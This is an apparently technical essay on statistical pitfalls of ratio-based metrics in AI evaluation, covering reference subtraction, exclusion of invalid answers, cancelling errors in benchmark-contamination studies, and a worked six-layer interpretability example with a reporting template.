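Subtracting the reference avoids an unstable denominator, but the difference can still depend on the reference. *Recovery after stroke* gives a formula for the correlation between a starting value and the change from it. By this formula, if the measurement and the reference are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the measurement minus the reference has a correlation of −0.71 with the reference. Subtracting a reference that predicts the measurement poorly also adds noise. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.3, the difference has 1.4 times the variance of the measurement. *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* found covariate adjustment the best choice in simulated clinical trials, and warned against simple change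 scores when the correlation is small to moderate.

*What Is the Numerical Nature of Pain Relief?* also prefers a covariate, noting that patients have to live with the pain that remains after treatment rather than the change in it. Evaluators can apply the same reasoning to a model about to be deployed, because its remaining failures matter more to its users than the share of failures removed.

Taking logarithms doesn't help when the denominator is small relative to its error. If every value has a standard error of 0.01, the first-order standard error of the log ratio is 0.06 at layer 4 and 1.0 at layer 6. The estimated reference at layer 6 also has a 16% chance of being negative, in which case its logarithm is undefined.

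Dividing every layer's value by one fixed number preserves the shape of the original curve. It also avoids the spurious correlations that a shared, varying denominator can cause, as the simulations in *A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data* confirm. But it can't show where an alteration is most selective, because it ignores how the random effect changes between layers.

Adding a constant is a simple form of shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards ordinary values. The ranking can depend on the constant. Layer 6 has a higher ratio than layer 4 with any constant below about 0.055, and a lower ratio with any constant above that. Evaluators who add a constant should show the ranking for several values of it.

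Clipping works well when the limit is meaningful, such as full success on a task. When clipping only removes awkward values, as in some fixes to the circuit faithfulness metric, a moderate miss and an enormous one can get the same score.

### How exclusion changes the population

Excluding weak or invalid items can greatly change which cases a score covers. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, models have to identify the root causes of software vulnerabilities. The scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. Gemma-4 therefore scored 100% with unreadable answers excluded and 0.2% with them counted as wrong.

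Neither figure is a good measure of how well Gemma-4 identifies root causes, because the 100% is based on two questions and the 0.2% mostly reflects the format of the answers. With standardised prompts and a better way of reading the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

Exclusion can also leave each model with a different set of items. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* calculates recovery only for cases that the unpatched model ranks correctly. In the hardest group of 50 cases, the model that averages its tokens ranked 28 correctly, and the one that compares them individually ranked 32 correctly. These two sets could share as few as ten cases (28 + 32 − 50), so a difference between the models' curves may partly reflect different texts. Comparing the models on only the shared cases would remove this problem but leave even less data.

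### Opposite errors that cancel

Pooling can let errors in opposite directions cancel. A study from August 2026 shows how large this effect can be, though it uses differences instead of ratios. The study concerns benchmark contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Some researchers try to suppress memorised answers as the model generates text, to restore the performance it would have had without the leak.

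In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods work. They trained a clean version of Llama-2 and a contaminated version that had seen 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question to estimate each model's chance of solving it.

The usual measure averages each model's results over all questions and then takes the difference between the averages. Suppose a method leaves the model's chance of success 0.2 too high on half of the questions and 0.2 too low on the other half. The difference between the averages is zero, even though the method hasn't restored the chance of success on any question. Averaging the absolute differences on each question instead gives 0.2.

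| Method | Average first | Gap per question | Gap per question, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.324 | 0.379 | 0.326 |
| LNE-blocking | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0.293 |
| RailCap | 0.079 | 0.163 | 0.191 |
| Failing every question | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.490 |

Averaging scores across questions before computing the error makes LNE-blocking, an existing method, look nearly perfect. Questions on which the model still did too well contributed 0.104 to the error, and those on which it did too badly contributed 0.084. The usual measure subtracts one from the other, leaving 0.021, while the per-question measure adds them, giving about 0.19. LNE-blocking therefore removes 94% of the gap without intervention under the usual measure, but 50% under the per-question measure.

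The last row shows a flaw in the plain per-question average. The clean model was weak, so a method that made the model fail every question would match, or nearly match, the clean model on most of them. Hou and colleagues therefore group the questions by the clean model's chance of solving them, average the gaps within each group, and then average the groups. Under this measure, failing every question is the worst strategy, and LNE-blocking removes only 10% of the gap.

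RailCap is Hou and colleagues' own method, but its lead over LNE-blocking doesn't depend on their grouping, because its plain per-question gap is also smaller. Their measure ignores the sign of each difference, so random errors can't cancel and even perfect restoration would not score zero. For example, two sets of 50 answers from the same clean model differed by an average of 0.041 per question. Giving every group equal weight can also amplify noise from groups with few questions, much as the mean of ratios amplifies noise from small denominators.

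### Applying the procedure to the six-layer example

Suppose every effect and reference in the six-layer example has an independent standard error of 0.01. The researcher wants to know where the chosen alteration changes the output most, and where it is most selective.

The fitted line has an intercept of 0.043 with a standard error of 0.051, so the usual test doesn't distinguish it from zero. But that intercept would add 4.3 to the ratio at layer 6 and only 0.24 at layer 4. The ratio has a correlation of −0.85 with the reference, almost entirely because of layer 6. Using the reference as a covariate doesn't show which layer stands out, because layer 6 is 0.042 above the line and layer 4 is 0.033 above it, a difference well within the error.

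| Layer | Reference in standard errors | Ratio | Fieller 95% set | Difference | Effect / average reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.93 to 1.56 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.7 | 1.39 to 2.04 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 15 | 2.0 | 1.74 to 2.33 | 0.15 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 18 | 2.0 | 1.78 to 2.27 | 0.18 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.0 | 1.72 to 2.36 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | above 3.3 or below −10.3 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

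Layer 6 falls far short of a threshold of 4 standard errors. If the researcher redraws all the values with these errors, layer 6 has the highest ratio about 84% of the time. In the other 16% or so, its reference comes out negative and it has the lowest ratio. Dividing by the average reference instead moves the peak to layer 4 and puts layer 6 last.

In the null test, layer 6 has the highest ratio in all 720 arrangements of the six effects among the layers. Even the smallest effect gives a ratio of 0.10/0.01 = 10 there, while no other layer can exceed 0.36/0.10 = 3.6. The location of the peak therefore depends only on the references.

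Suppose the true ratio in the simulation is 3 at layer 4 and 2 at every other layer, with the same references and errors. Layer 6 would still have a higher ratio than layer 4 in about 22% of samples. Applying the threshold to layer 6 would remove most of these false peaks.

| Conclusion | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is largest at layer 4 | Yes | It leads layer 3 by 0.06, about four standard errors |
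| The difference is largest at layer 4 | Uncertain | It leads layer 3 by 0.03, only 1.5 standard errors |
| The alteration beats a random one at layer 1 | Not shown | The difference is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.014 |
| The ratio at layer 6 is 10 | No | The data set no upper limit on it |
| The effect at layer 6 is over three times the random effect | Yes | 0.10 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.07, about 2.2 standard errors |

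The weak reference at layer 6 therefore casts doubt on how selective the alteration is there, but not on whether it is selective. The researcher can test whether the effect is more than three times the reference without dividing by it, which avoids an unstable ratio.

### A reporting template

Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmark releases state how many answers were invalid and how they were treated in the denominator. They also recommend saving the raw outputs so that other researchers can try a different denominator without rerunning the model. The template below adds the other checks, with entries from the six-layer example.

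| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Where does the chosen alteration affect the output more than a random one of the same size? |
| Meaning of 0 and 1 | 0: no effect. 1: the same effect as a random alteration |
| Both parts | Effect, reference and difference for all six layers, each with its standard error |
| Proportionality | Intercept 0.043 (standard error 0.051); correlation of ratio with reference −0.85 |
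| Threshold and exclusions | 4 standard errors, set in advance; layer 6 excluded (effect 0.10, reference 0.01) |
| Averaging | None; each layer has its own ratio |
| Intervals | Fieller, 95% |
| Second reference | Average random effect over all layers; the peak moves from layer 6 to layer 4 |
| Null test | Layer 6 has the highest ratio in all 720 shuffles |
| Known-peak simulation | Layer 6 outranks a true peak at layer 4 in about 22% of samples before exclusion |
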